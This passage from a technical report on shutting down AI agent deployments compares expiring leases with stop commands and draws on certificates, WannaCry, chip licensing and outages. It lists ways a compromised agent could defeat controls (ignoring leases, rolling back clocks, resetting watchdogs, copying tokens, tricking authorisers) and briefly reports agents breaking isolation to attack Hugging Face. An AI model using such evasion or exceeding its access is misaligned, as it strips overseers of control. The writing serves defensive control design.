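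2. The renewal service checks that no stop order covers this worker. It then returns a signed grant for 60 seconds that repeats the random number, so that nobody can pass off an old grant as a new one.
3. The worker sets its lease to end at 14:01:00, which is 60 seconds after it sent the request, however long the grant took to arrive.
4. The worker asks again after 20 seconds. If that attempt fails, it tries at 40 seconds and once more just before the 60 seconds are up. Each success starts a new lease, counted from the request that succeeded.
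5. If the lease runs out before a new grant arrives, the worker stops.

To stop the worker, a controller tells the service to refuse the worker's requests. The worker sent its last successful request before the service granted it, so the lease ends at most 60 seconds after that grant, plus any clock drift. The controller can rely on this limit without receiving any message from the worker, as long as the worker follows the procedure.

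Counting from the request matters because a grant can arrive late. Suppose a faulty relay holds one back for an hour. A worker that counted from the arrival would start a fresh minute of work long after the controllers thought it had stopped. Gray and Cheriton deal with delay by subtraction. Their formula for the time the holder can actually use is

t<sub>c</sub> = max(0, t<sub>s</sub> − (m<sub>prop</sub> + 2m<sub>proc</sub>) − ε)

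where t<sub>s</sub> is the term that the server grants, m<sub>prop</sub> the time a message spends travelling, m<sub>proc</sub> the time each end takes to process it, and ε an allowance for differences between clocks. If the message takes 0.3 seconds in all and the allowance is 0.1 seconds, a 60-second lease is worth 59.6 seconds to its holder. The formula also shows why a very short lease is useless on a slow network, since the lease can run out before the holder receives it.

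The clocks need only run at nearly the same speed, not agree on the time of day, because the grant can specify a duration. If the worker's clock runs slow by one part in 10,000, its 60 seconds last 60.006 seconds. A slow clock on the worker or a fast one at the service is dangerous because the service will then treat the lease as expired while the worker is still using it. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals.

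Suspended machines are a bigger problem than clock drift. If someone suspends a virtual machine for an hour, its clock may stop, and the machine can resume with what appears to be 30 seconds left on its lease. A program can also check a 60-second lease at second 59, freeze for half a minute while the system is busy, and then send an email after the lease has expired. The worker therefore needs a clock that keeps counting during a suspension, and the services that receive its requests should also check the lease.

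The renewal service can crash too. Gray and Cheriton's server needs to store only the length of the longest lease it has granted, and after a restart it waits that long before changing any file. Similarly, a renewal service that has lost its records can grant nothing for 60 seconds plus a margin for clock drift, by which time every worker that obeys its lease will have stopped.

Operators can combine stop commands with expiring leases. The controller sends a stop command, which takes effect within a second or so if the connection is working, and tells the service to refuse renewals so that the lease expires even if the command doesn't arrive. If the service renews every lease automatically, an agent can keep misbehaving until someone notices and decides to stop it. Operators can instead require a person to respond before the service renews a lease, much as OpenAI's planned tool would end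 an evaluation if the staff it paged did not respond.

### The cost in false stops

A worker stops when it cannot renew its lease, so communication failures can cause false stops. Suppose each renewal attempt fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. A worker that tries at 20, 40 and just under 60 seconds after its last success stops only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. Most first attempts succeed, so each worker starts a new lease about every 20 seconds, or 4,320 times a day. Across 1,000 workers, that makes 4.3 million leases a day, about four of which end in a false stop.

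The number of attempts makes a large difference.

| Attempts in each 60-second lease | Renewal requests per second, 1,000 workers | False stops per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 14,400 |
| 2 | 33 | 288 |
| 3 | 50 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.06 |

A fourth attempt would cut false stops to about one every 17 days but add 17 requests a second. These figures are optimistic because failures often come in groups. If a congested link drops the first request, it is more likely to drop the second.

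When the renewal service itself goes down, every renewal attempt fails. An outage of up to 40 seconds stops no workers, since each has renewed within the last 20 seconds and has at least 40 left. An outage of 50 seconds stops about half the workers, and one longer than 60 seconds stops all 1,000. With a ten-minute lease and three evenly spaced attempts, a five-minute outage would stop no workers, but controllers that couldn't reach a worker directly would have to wait ten minutes to be sure it had stopped.

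When the control plane failed in OpenAI's December 2024 outage, the first cluster took more than an hour to recover. If workers in the affected clusters had been renewing 60-second leases through the control plane, all of them would have stopped.

### Web certificates

Both designs have been tried on a large scale on the web. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain cryptographic key belongs to that site. An organisation called a certificate authority issues it. Anyone who copies the site's private key can impersonate the site, so the authority must be able to withdraw the certificate before it expires.

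For years, browsers checked whether a certificate was still good mainly by querying the authority that issued it, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If no answer came, most browsers connected anyway, because refusing would have made every site unreachable whenever its authority's server went down.

That choice made the check nearly useless against the attack it was meant to stop. To exploit a stolen key, a thief usually has to control part of the network between the user and the site, and from there can often block the query too. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, compared such checks in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps when you crash. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* similarly concludes that browsers either skipped the check or ran it in a way that gave no security benefit. The authorities still had to answer the queries, and Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit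 authority that issues free certificates, was handling about 12 billion a day.

Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* cites the cost of running the service and the privacy risk that queries could show Let's Encrypt which sites people visit. Let's Encrypt still publishes lists of revoked certificates, which browser makers can collect and distribute so that browsers don't have to send a query for each visit.

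The alternative is a certificate that expires too soon to need revoking. Let's Encrypt made such certificates generally available around the turn of 2026, and heise online's *Let's Encrypt* gives their lifetime as 160 hours, a little under seven days. They carry no address for a revocation check. Even if nobody notices that a key has been copied, the thief can use it for at most 160 hours, compared with up to 2,160 hours for a 90-day certificate. The authority would still need some form of revocation to cut off a site sooner.

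Short-lived certificates are still optional. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* notes that Google Trust Services issues them too. The lifetimes of ordinary certificates are also getting shorter, though they are still long compared with a 60-second lease. Encryption Consulting reports that one of Let's Encrypt's standard types went down to 45 days on 13 May 2026. By October, Let's Encrypt had 64-day certificates of another type in its test environment. The industry's maximum is due to fall to 47 days by 2029.

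### The WannaCry stop domain

WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world on 12 May 2017, encrypted files on Windows computers and demanded payment to restore them. Each copy first tried to open a web page at a long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered. If the page loaded, the program exited; otherwise it encrypted files and looked for other computers to infect.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the domain that day to track the infections, not knowing that this would stop the worm. From then on, new copies did no harm on machines that could reach the domain.

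The worm carried on if a machine couldn't reach the domain. Many large organisations send all their web traffic through an intermediate server called a proxy, and the worm's request failed on those networks because it didn't use the proxy. The request also failed where a security filter blocked the domain as malicious. The domain also had to stay online, and attackers tried to knock it offline with floods of traffic. Reaching the domain didn't help computers whose files the worm had already encrypted.

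WannaCry kept running when the domain it checked did not answer, just as browsers accepted certificates when an OCSP server did not answer. If the worm had run only while the domain answered, an isolated computer would have been safe, and taking the domain offline would have stopped new copies everywhere. An AI worker that checks a web page for a stop order has the same weakness, because it will keep running if the page is down, a firewall blocks the request, or someone misconfigures the network.

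### When the renewal service fails

Short leases make every worker depend on the renewal service. Website operators have raised the same objection to short-lived certificates. In the forum thread *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, one user argues that weekly renewal relies on the authority never going down and nothing breaking locally, and says nobody wants to be "on a dog leash" checking it every week. The worry has some basis, since Encryption Consulting reports that a brief outage interrupted the issuing of certificates five days before the May 2026 change.

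One answer to the objection is a longer lease, since a site with days left on its certificate keeps working through a brief outage. Another is to run the service on several machines. Gray and Cheriton analysed a single server, but *FaTLease* (2008) describes an algorithm that lets a group of servers agree on leases. In experiments, the algorithm handled tens of thousands of leases at once and negotiated thousands a second, on both local and long-distance networks. The 1,000 workers in the example need 50 renewals a second, so capacity shouldn't be an obstacle.

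Adding renewal servers creates a new way for workers to miss a stop command. Suppose three servers can each grant leases alone, and one is in data centre C when the centre's outside connections fail. The controllers tell the other two to refuse renewals, but the third never gets the message and keeps C's workers running. The servers should therefore grant a lease only if a majority agree, so that a server cut off from the others cannot renew anything.

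The service that renews leases can fail even if it is well built, and an attacker may try to bring it down. If the attack succeeds, the whole deployment stops when it should not. If the deployment relies only on stop commands, a successful attack on the control channel leaves it running when it should stop. A hospital that relies on the system may therefore reasonably choose stop commands alone, while a laboratory testing a dangerous model may choose leases.

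### Who checks the lease

A lease that the worker itself checks works only if the worker obeys it. Gray and Cheriton say that their guarantee holds only if the machines and the network don't suffer certain Byzantine failures, including clock failures. A compromised worker can ignore the end of its lease, set its clock back, or delete the code that checks the time. If an AI agent fully controls its machine, such a lease is no more reliable than a stop command.

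The remedy is to have another machine check whether the permission has expired. Web browsers already do this with certificates. A website with an expired certificate can keep running, but browsers will warn visitors or refuse to connect, whatever the site's own clock shows. In an AI deployment, the model servers, the gateway and the network switches can each cut off a worker when its lease runs out, without needing a new order from outside.

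The permissions that OpenAI's inference engines store from Control Room resemble short leases. The engines enforce the time limit, so an agent cannot extend it by tampering with its own sandbox.

Data centre C's checking equipment also has to be inside the building. If C has its own model servers, they must hold leases issued from outside C and stop serving when those leases expire. Otherwise the workers and model servers in C could keep working together for as long as the partition lasts.

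Many servers have a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts the machine unless software resets the timer regularly. This works well when a program hangs, but a compromised worker can keep resetting the timer, and a restart may bring the agent back. A timer that cut the power and accepted only signed renewals from an outside service would be much harder to defeat.

### Short-lived credentials for agents

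The NCSC's advice to give agents short-lived credentials applies the same principle. Suppose the gateway issues an agent a token for a customer database at 13:50, the agent copies it to a shared file, and at 14:00 the operator orders the gateway to stop issuing tokens. If tokens last an hour, the copy works until 14:50 unless somebody discovers it and revokes the token. If they last five minutes, the copy stops working at 13:55, and every token issued before 14:00 expires by 14:05. The operator doesn't need to know how many copies exist or where they are.

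Tokens that expire sooner must be renewed more often. If 1,000 agents each use four services and renew every token halfway through its life, five-minute tokens require about 27 renewals a second and hour-long tokens about two. Any long-lived key for obtaining new tokens has to stay in the vault, or the agent could renew its own access.

A token's expiry doesn't always end access. Some databases check a token only when a connection opens, so an agent that connects just before its token expires may still be reading records an hour later. The operator can have the gateway close every connection when its token expires. Connections that don't pass through the gateway need a time limit set at the database.

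### Operating licences for AI chips

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposes using expiring licences to control AI chips. A security module would block a chip unless its software was up to date and, where required, it had a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence key periodically. The proposal was aimed mainly at export controls. If a smuggler diverted a shipment, the issuer could refuse to renew the chips' licences.

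Renewal could also depend on what the owner does with the chips. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), Tim Fist of CNAS suggests a rule that would let a developer deploy a model only if it had passed a particular safety evaluation.

Many AI chips already have some of the necessary security features, and some commercial products use hardware licences. But CNAS warns that manufacturers don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection. Petrie (2024) studied a quicker version that would use firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, and judged it technically feasible but only a partial solution.

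Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a more secure version built into the circuits. He rejects a stop command because, as with data centre C, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. His design would scatter thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and would work as follows.

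1. The block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its operation, and the chip's results become useless.

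The allowance is measured in operations, so the block needs no clock that an attacker could slow down. But this means the licence has no fixed end date. An allowance sized for one day at full speed would last ten days on a chip running at a tenth of that speed.

The owner, who may be the adversary, has physical possession of the machine that checks the lease. Petrie proposes using many redundant blocks, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits next to them. He estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an Nvidia H100 chip. An AI agent that had taken over a server's software would find the check even harder to defeat, because no software can rewrite a key fixed in the circuits. It could still try to steal the authoriser's signing key or trick the authoriser into renewing the lease.

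In Petrie's example of a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences a day for every block, the licensing service would have to issue about 23,000 licences a second. To keep chips running during network failures, he suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the chips would eventually stop permanently, so he recommends storing backups of the keys in several places.

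Licences that last for days are better suited to dealing with stolen chips and international agreements than to stopping a misbehaving agent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's production systems over about three days in July 2026, and a licence issued on the first morning might not have expired until the attack was over. An operator would still need leases of a minute or so on the model servers and the gateway.

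US legislation has so far moved towards tracking chips rather than licensing them. An early version of the Chip Security Act would have required officials to assess whether chips needed further mechanisms, including a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, has opposed kill switches under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

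The later text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, is more cautious. It would require exported AI chips to have some means of showing whether anyone has illegally diverted them, but states that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch". This wording is weaker than the explicit ban described in Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill. It only avoids ordering the Secretary to require such a mechanism, and it leaves manufacturers free to build one. The amendment's requirements also don't apply to chips inside the United States, where many of the largest AI data centres are.

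In early December 2026 the act was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The same week Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its own tracking software. Either measure could help a regulator find a diverted chip, but the chip would keep running in the meantime.

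## Redundant routes and shared points of failure

A lease stops a worker that loses contact, but every worker then needs regular renewals to keep running. A stop command has to arrive at least once. With either method, the operator needs routes that keep working when part of the network fails.

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone cuts the controllers off from some or all of the workers. If every line into data centre A passes through one router, that router is a single point of failure for 400 workers. Two routes are disjoint if they share no relay, so losing any one relay breaks at most one of them.

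Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the largest number of disjoint routes between two nodes with no direct link equals the smallest number of relays whose removal would separate them. *Multi-hop Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Honest Dealer Made Practical* (2019) illustrates this with a cube. Three disjoint routes run along the edges from one corner to the opposite one, and separating those two corners requires removing three others.

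An engineer can apply the theorem to a network diagram by looking for weak points instead of counting cables. Suppose the diagram shows three routes into A, but the management network and the outside carrier's line both pass through the same router at the building's entrance. Removing that router and the control plane's relay would cut A off, so A has only two disjoint routes.

The theorem can fail when links come and go. *Reliable Communication in a Dynamic Network in the Presence of Byzantine Faults* (Maurer, Tixeuil and Defago, 2014) gives a small example with three relays, a, b and c. The links are up at times that let a message travel only through a then c, c then b, or a then b. Any two of these routes share a relay, so no two are disjoint, yet losing any single relay still leaves one route open. For a network whose links change during the day, it is safer to count how many relays must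 be lost to break contact than to count disjoint routes.

### Common-cause failures

Suppose each route to a worker fails 5% of the time. If the controllers send a stop order to 1,000 workers over one route each, it misses 50 of them on average. With three independent routes to each worker, a worker misses the order only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 0.000125. The order then misses an average of 0.125 workers per shutdown, or one worker in every eight shutdowns.

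The average doesn't show how the failures are distributed. In the example, each route into a data centre runs through a single relay that serves the whole data centre. If the failures occur in the relays, the average is still 0.125, but almost every shutdown signal reaches every recipient, and about one in 2,700 misses an entire data centre.

Now add a 1% chance of a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables all the supposedly independent routes at once.

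| Disjoint routes | Average workers unreached, independent failures only | With a 1% common-cause failure added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 59.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 10.0 |

About 99 shutdowns in 100 reach all or nearly all nodes, and the other one reaches none, so the average of ten doesn't represent ten stragglers that an engineer could fence by hand. Adding routes beyond the second hardly changes that average. Halving the chance of the common-cause failure would reduce the average for three routes to about 5, which no number of additional routes could do.

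The 1% is only an illustration. An operator will rarely know the real figure, but the causes are easier to identify. Three routes may use routers with the same faulty software, run through the same trench, or draw on the same power supply. The controllers may also need the same login service before they can use any of the routes. Network diagrams usually omit these dependencies. If engineers add them as nodes that a route has to pass through, Menger's theorem applies to them too, and a diagram that showed three disjoint routes may then show only one.

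### Routes past compromised relays

A compromised relay can alter an order as well as drop it, so the number of routes the operator needs depends on whether workers can check who issued the order. If controllers sign their orders, workers can detect a forged or altered one, and f+1 disjoint routes are enough to withstand f compromised relays. Without signatures, the control channel needs 2f+1 disjoint routes, and a worker accepts an order only when f+1 copies match.

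For unsigned messages, Dolev (1982) proved in *The Byzantine generals strike again* that reaching agreement despite f faulty computers requires a network connectivity of at least 2f+1. Connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits the network. His other condition, that fewer than a third of all the computers are faulty, deals with senders that may themselves lie. Maurer and colleagues proved matching limits for changing networks, with and without signatures.

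The case of one compromised relay (f = 1) shows where the numbers come from.

1. With one route, the relay drops the order and the worker receives nothing. Signatures make no difference.
2. With two routes and signed orders, the compromised relay can drop its copy or alter it. An altered copy fails the signature check, and the honest relay delivers the real one.
3. With two routes and no signatures, the worker may receive "stop" on the first and "keep running" on the second. Perhaps the controller sent "stop" and the second relay changed it, or perhaps the controller sent "keep running" and the first relay changed it. The worker receives exactly the same messages in both cases, so any rule for choosing between them is wrong in one.
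4. With three routes and no signatures, two honest relays deliver the same order and the worker follows the majority.

The argument in step 3 also works for larger numbers, with two groups of f relays in place of the two single relays.

A worker could get around step 3 by stopping whenever any route carries a stop order. Two unsigned routes would then be enough to prevent a missed stop, but an intruder who compromised one relay could cause a false stop at any time.

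In the example, three relays lead into each data centre. If the controllers sign their orders, the workers in A still receive them when two of A's relays are compromised. Without signatures, they can tolerate only one compromised relay. An intruder who controls all three relays can cut off A's 400 workers, even though the six relays elsewhere are not compromised.

When routes pass through several relays, an intruder who controls one relay could also send several forged copies of an order, each with a different invented route, so that they look independent. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, prevents this by having each honest relay add the name of the neighbour that handed it the message. Every forged copy then carries the name of at least one faulty relay, so f faulty relays cannot produce more than f copies that seem independent.

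Signing messages reduces the number of separate routes needed for reliable communication. Maurer and colleagues measured the effect using data from a 2005 conference, where participants carried devices that recorded their contacts. They took the ten participants with the most contacts and assumed that one of them might be compromised. At 9:15 a.m., 60% of pairs met directly within ten minutes. Relaying messages through the others raised the share that could communicate reliably to 80% without signatures and 100% with them.

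They still recommend keeping an unsigned channel as well, because cryptographic software has flaws. In 2014 engineers discovered one called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, which much of the web relied on for encryption. If such a flaw exposed the controllers' signing keys, the operator could send a repair or new keys over the unsigned channel, which needs no cryptography. In the example, three disjoint routes would be enough for that if at most one relay into each data centre was compromised.

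### Hubs, trees, flooding and gossip

The controllers don't have to contact every worker themselves, since workers can pass an order on. Four common arrangements trade off the number of messages against the damage a failure does.

| Arrangement | Messages for 1,000 workers | What one failure can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hub: one node sends to every worker | 1,000 | If the hub fails, nobody receives the order |
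| Tree: each node passes the order to about ten others | 1,000 | A failed worker near the top cuts off 99 others |
| Flooding: each worker passes the order to all its neighbours, here ten | About 9,000 | Cuts off only workers with no other path |
| Gossip: each worker repeatedly passes the order to others at random | About 7,000 | Wastes a few messages |

A hub is the simplest to build and check, because one node keeps the whole list. A tree spreads the work and still reaches 1,000 workers in three steps, but it is fragile. Each crashed worker cuts off about two running ones on average. With an average of 2.3 workers down at any moment, the order would fail to reach about four that are still running. If a tenth of the workers silently drop messages, about 18% of the rest never receive it. Dolev remarks that in a tree almost any faulty node can prevent agreement.

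Flooding delivers an order wherever any working path exists, though it sends many duplicates. In this example, gossip sends about as many messages as flooding but needs no fixed map of neighbours. Its simplest version, called push, works as follows.

1. A controller sends a signed stop order to at least one worker.
2. In each round, every worker that has the order picks another worker at random and sends it a copy.
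3. A worker that receives the order for the first time checks the signature, stops its agents, and joins in the sending from the next round.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the workers stop sending.

Step 3 requires the worker to keep its messaging software running after it has stopped its agents, so that it can still pass the order on.

The number of workers with the order almost doubles each round at first, because few messages go to workers that already have it. After ten rounds, a little over half of the 1,000 have it. The number without it eventually shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 a round, and the last few workers take several rounds to reach. *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited* (Doerr and Kostrygin, 2023) works out the expected time for this push version and two others. In the pull version, workers without the order ask others at random for it. In push–pull, every worker contacts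 another at random, and either one can pass the order to the other.

| Version | Expected rounds for n workers, give or take a few | 1,000 workers | 1,000 workers, half of all contacts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | log<sub>2</sub> n + ln n | 17 | 31 |
| Pull | log<sub>2</sub> n + log<sub>2</sub> ln n | 13 | 27 |
| Push–pull | log<sub>3</sub> n + log<sub>2</sub> ln n | 9 | 16 |

The last column uses the two researchers' separate formulas for unreliable contacts. Because the times grow with the logarithm of n, a deployment of 100,000 workers needs only about 28 rounds of push. Long delays are rare because the chance of running r rounds over the expected time falls exponentially with r.

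Randomized rumor spreading requires extra messages, partly because nodes in the basic version cannot tell when everyone has the order, as *Simple and Optimal Randomized Fault-Tolerant Rumor Spreading* (2012) notes. A fixed schedule could reach 1,000 workers in ten rounds, but according to *Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2010), such schedules suffer greatly from failures.

### Silent and lying nodes in a gossip network

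A silent node accepts messages but passes nothing on. If a tenth of the workers were silent, push would take about 18 rounds instead of 17 to reach the others. *Optimal epidemic dissemination* (2017) proves that pull still reaches every working node in time proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes when any fixed fraction of nodes or messages fails.

An intruder who can choose which links to cut is more dangerous than random failure. Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser (2019), in *Robustness of Randomized Rumour Spreading*, found that push may slow down significantly even if an intruder can change only a small fraction of each node's links, while pull was robust in every case they considered. With pull, a worker returning from repair will also check for any stop order it missed, but workers have to keep checking even when there is no order to fetch.

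Nodes that send false messages do far more harm if orders are unsigned. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025), which proposes that AI agents coordinate through gossip, warns that false statements spread as fast as true ones. One malicious agent can influence the whole system if nobody validates the updates.

Without signatures, a worker can protect itself by waiting for copies from several senders. In *On Diffusing Updates in a Byzantine Environment*, Malkhi, Mansour and Reiter study a rule under which a node accepts an update only after receiving it from t different nodes. This is safe if fewer than t nodes are faulty and at least t correct nodes start with the update.

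The rule makes gossip much slower, because nothing spreads until some node has t copies. If t is three and the controllers give an order directly to ten workers, about 20 rounds would pass before any other worker had copies from three of them. With signatures, one copy is enough, and the order would reach all 1,000 workers in about 14 rounds. A compromised node can also send unlimited junk, and Malkhi and colleagues point out that a cap on incoming messages would let the junk crowd out real ones.

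In an AI deployment, gossip can also conflict with keeping agents isolated. It requires workers to send each other messages, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another. An operator who wants gossip should run it between the relays or the servers' management chips, on a network that the agents' sandboxes can't use.

### Out-of-band management

An out-of-band control network does not rely on the network it manages. In the example, the separate management network and the outside carrier's line are meant to be out-of-band, while orders sent through the cluster's own control plane are in-band. The in-band route is convenient because it already exists, but it is likely to fail along with the cluster it controls.

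On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring service at OpenAI overloaded the control planes that engineers needed to remove it. The service had passed a test the day before. Each node made requests that took more work to process in larger clusters, and the test cluster was too small to show the effect. According to OpenAI, the team was mainly worried about how much memory and processor time the service would use, so it checked those but not the load on the Kubernetes API servers.

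The rollout started at 2:51 pm Pacific time. Alerts fired at 3:13, and engineers soon found the cause. But the rollout did not finish until 3:20, and conditions got worse until 3:40.

The delay came from the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into network addresses. Programs that are already running should be able to work for a while without the control plane, but OpenAI's programs found one another through DNS, which depended on the control plane. Each node kept a cache of recent DNS answers, so at first there was no visible harm. Over the next 20 minutes the cached answers expired and services lost contact with each other. The nodes then sent more queries to the DNS servers, which put more load on the control plane.

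Engineers simultaneously shrank the clusters to reduce the number of requests, blocked network access to the administrative interfaces so that the API servers could catch up, and gave those servers more capacity. These steps restored enough control for the engineers to remove the monitoring service from some clusters and move traffic there. Other clusters kept having problems because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time. ChatGPT did not recover fully until 7:01 pm.

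OpenAI attributes the slow repair to a "locked out effect". A stop order sent through the same API servers would probably have failed too, for between 80 minutes and more than four hours depending on the cluster. A separate management network would have helped only if its tools could find the machines without the failed DNS. OpenAI promised to provide emergency access, make running services less dependent on the control plane, test them without it, and practise replacing a whole cluster quickly.

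Facebook's out-of-band network failed along with its main network on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command meant to measure spare capacity, and it disconnected all of the company's data centres from one another. Facebook (2021) reports that an audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

A safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers withdraw their addresses from the internet if they can't reach the data centres, on the assumption that their own connection is faulty. This time they all did so at once, although they were still working. Without DNS, many of the internal tools for diagnosing an outage stopped working. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down and the equipment was designed to be hard to modify.

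Facebook doesn't explain why the out-of-band access was down, but one incident removed both routes, which is the 1% case in the earlier calculation. The company still considers the strict security worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. The operator of an AI deployment also has to consider how long a dangerous system would keep running while someone gets physical access.

### Why a stop path needs exercise

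An unused route can break without anyone noticing. A stop mechanism in regular use can also hide a fault, as happened at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors.

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, popular software for building websites. An internal testing tool didn't support the new limit. Nobody needed the tool then, so engineers decided to turn it off with a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems.

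Cloudflare (2025) reports that it had used this kill switch several times before and that staff followed the standard procedure. But they had never applied it to an "execute" rule, which runs a second set of rules. The switch correctly made the software skip the second set. Later code then tried to read the results of the skipped rules, which didn't exist, and crashed. The error had been in the code for many years.

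The order took effect at 08:47 UTC and had reached the entire network by 08:48. Sites that used an older version of Cloudflare's software with a common set of rules returned an error code instead of the page. This affected about 28% of the web traffic the company serves. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, and staff had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12.

An AI operator would make the equivalent mistake by testing a stop order on chat servers and assuming it also works on training jobs. Each kind of worker needs its own test, and so does each kind of stop, because pausing an agent and revoking its credentials run different code.

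The outage spread within seconds because the kill switch used a system that sends changes to every server at once. Cloudflare normally releases new software in stages, and it has since extended this to most configuration changes. An emergency leaves no time to send a stop order in stages, but an operator can rehearse one that way by sending a test order to one worker of each kind, then to a rack, then to a data centre.

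Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's own security systems also slowed the repair by keeping staff from the tools they needed. Staff had the same problem during a longer outage on 18 November, which also took down Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human. Cloudflare's customer login page used Turnstile, so customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings.

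Cloudflare's remedy for its staff was a better "break glass" procedure, which lets certain people raise their own access rights in an emergency. Before the outages, only a handful of people could use the procedure, and it gave them access to few tools. Cloudflare later reported that it had audited the tools staff need in an emergency and built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services. More than 200 people practised using them on 7 April 2026. Intruders could also exploit emergency access, so an AI operator might limit it to stopping workers and require the ordinary procedure for resuming them.

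### Finding hidden dependencies

Each of these companies had trouble because of a dependency it hadn't planned for. An operator can look for such dependencies in advance by tracing one stop order from the decision to the stopped worker and listing everything the order depends on.

To stop worker 417 in data centre B, for example, an engineer has to receive the alert, log in with a code from her phone, find a controller by name, and send the order through a relay to software on the worker. Each step depends on other systems. The login service may check her code on a server in B, and that server may find its database through the same DNS as everything else. She traces each dependency until she reaches something a person can operate by hand. Anything that appears on all three routes is a possible source of common-cause failure.

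The list will still be incomplete, because people forget dependencies that have never failed. The next step is to disable each item in a drill and try to stop some real workers without it.

| What the order needs | What to remove in the drill | What the drill might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Names | DNS | Tools that contain no fixed addresses |
| Login | The usual login service | Emergency accounts that have expired or that nobody can find |
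| Network | Each route in turn, then the whole ordinary network | An out-of-band route that crosses the ordinary network |
| Control software | The cluster's API servers | Stop tools that call those servers |
| Staff access | Remote access of every kind | Locked doors, or a night shift without the right badge |

Drills that are too short or too small can give false confidence. OpenAI's caches hid the loss of DNS for up to 20 minutes, so a ten-minute drill might have ended before anything went wrong. A drill should last longer than the longest cache lifetime and include the largest cluster, since the fault in OpenAI's monitoring service appeared only above a certain size. Facebook had long run "storm drills", taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Those drills helped its engineers bring services back gradually in 2021 without overloading the power systems, but none had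 simulated the loss of the entire network between data centres.

Successful drills are weak evidence against rare failures. If a stop path fails 1% of the time, it has an 82% chance of passing 20 drills in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, an operator would need 299 consecutive successes, which would take almost six years of weekly drills. Deliberately removing a suspected dependency is much quicker, because one drill is usually enough to find out whether the stop path relies on it.

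## Proving that a command is genuine

A drill that confirms a stop order reaches a worker doesn't show whether the worker would reject the same order from an intruder.

Authenticity means an order comes from a controller entitled to give it. Integrity means nobody has changed it on the way. Freshness means it is new, not a recording of an old order. An order can be authentic and intact but not fresh, as when an intruder records Monday's order to resume work and sends it again on Wednesday.

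### What encryption leaves out

Encryption hides a message from anyone without the key, but on its own it doesn't prove who wrote the message.

Some ciphers encrypt a message by flipping certain bits, and only someone with the key knows which. Suppose an order has a two-bit action field, with 01 for "stop" and 10 for "resume". An attacker who controls a relay and knows where the field is can change "stop" to "resume" by flipping both encrypted bits, without having the key or reading the message.

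Whether a secret key can prove that a command is genuine depends on who else holds it. If the controllers and all 1,000 workers share one key, any worker can forge an order that the other 999 will accept. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that intruders can steal keys when organisations share them among agents, never change them or protect them poorly. Authenticated encryption, a common improvement, adds a check value that exposes flipped bits. However, any worker with the shared key can still produce a valid check value, and a recorded message still passes the check when someone resends it.

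A digital signature removes the need for a shared secret. The controller signs each order with a private key, and the workers hold a matching public key that can only check signatures, so an intruder who takes over a worker still can't forge an order. In Ed25519, a widely used scheme, a signature is 64 bytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in well under a millisecond.

### A signed stop order

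Suppose controller 2 decides at 14:05 to stop every agent in data centre B.

| Field | Content | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Controller 2 | The worker wouldn't know which public key to use |
| Target | All workers in B | A relay could deliver an order meant for one worker to all 1,000 |
| Action | Stop | A relay could present the order as a resume |
| Sequence number | 5127 | An intruder could send the order again later |
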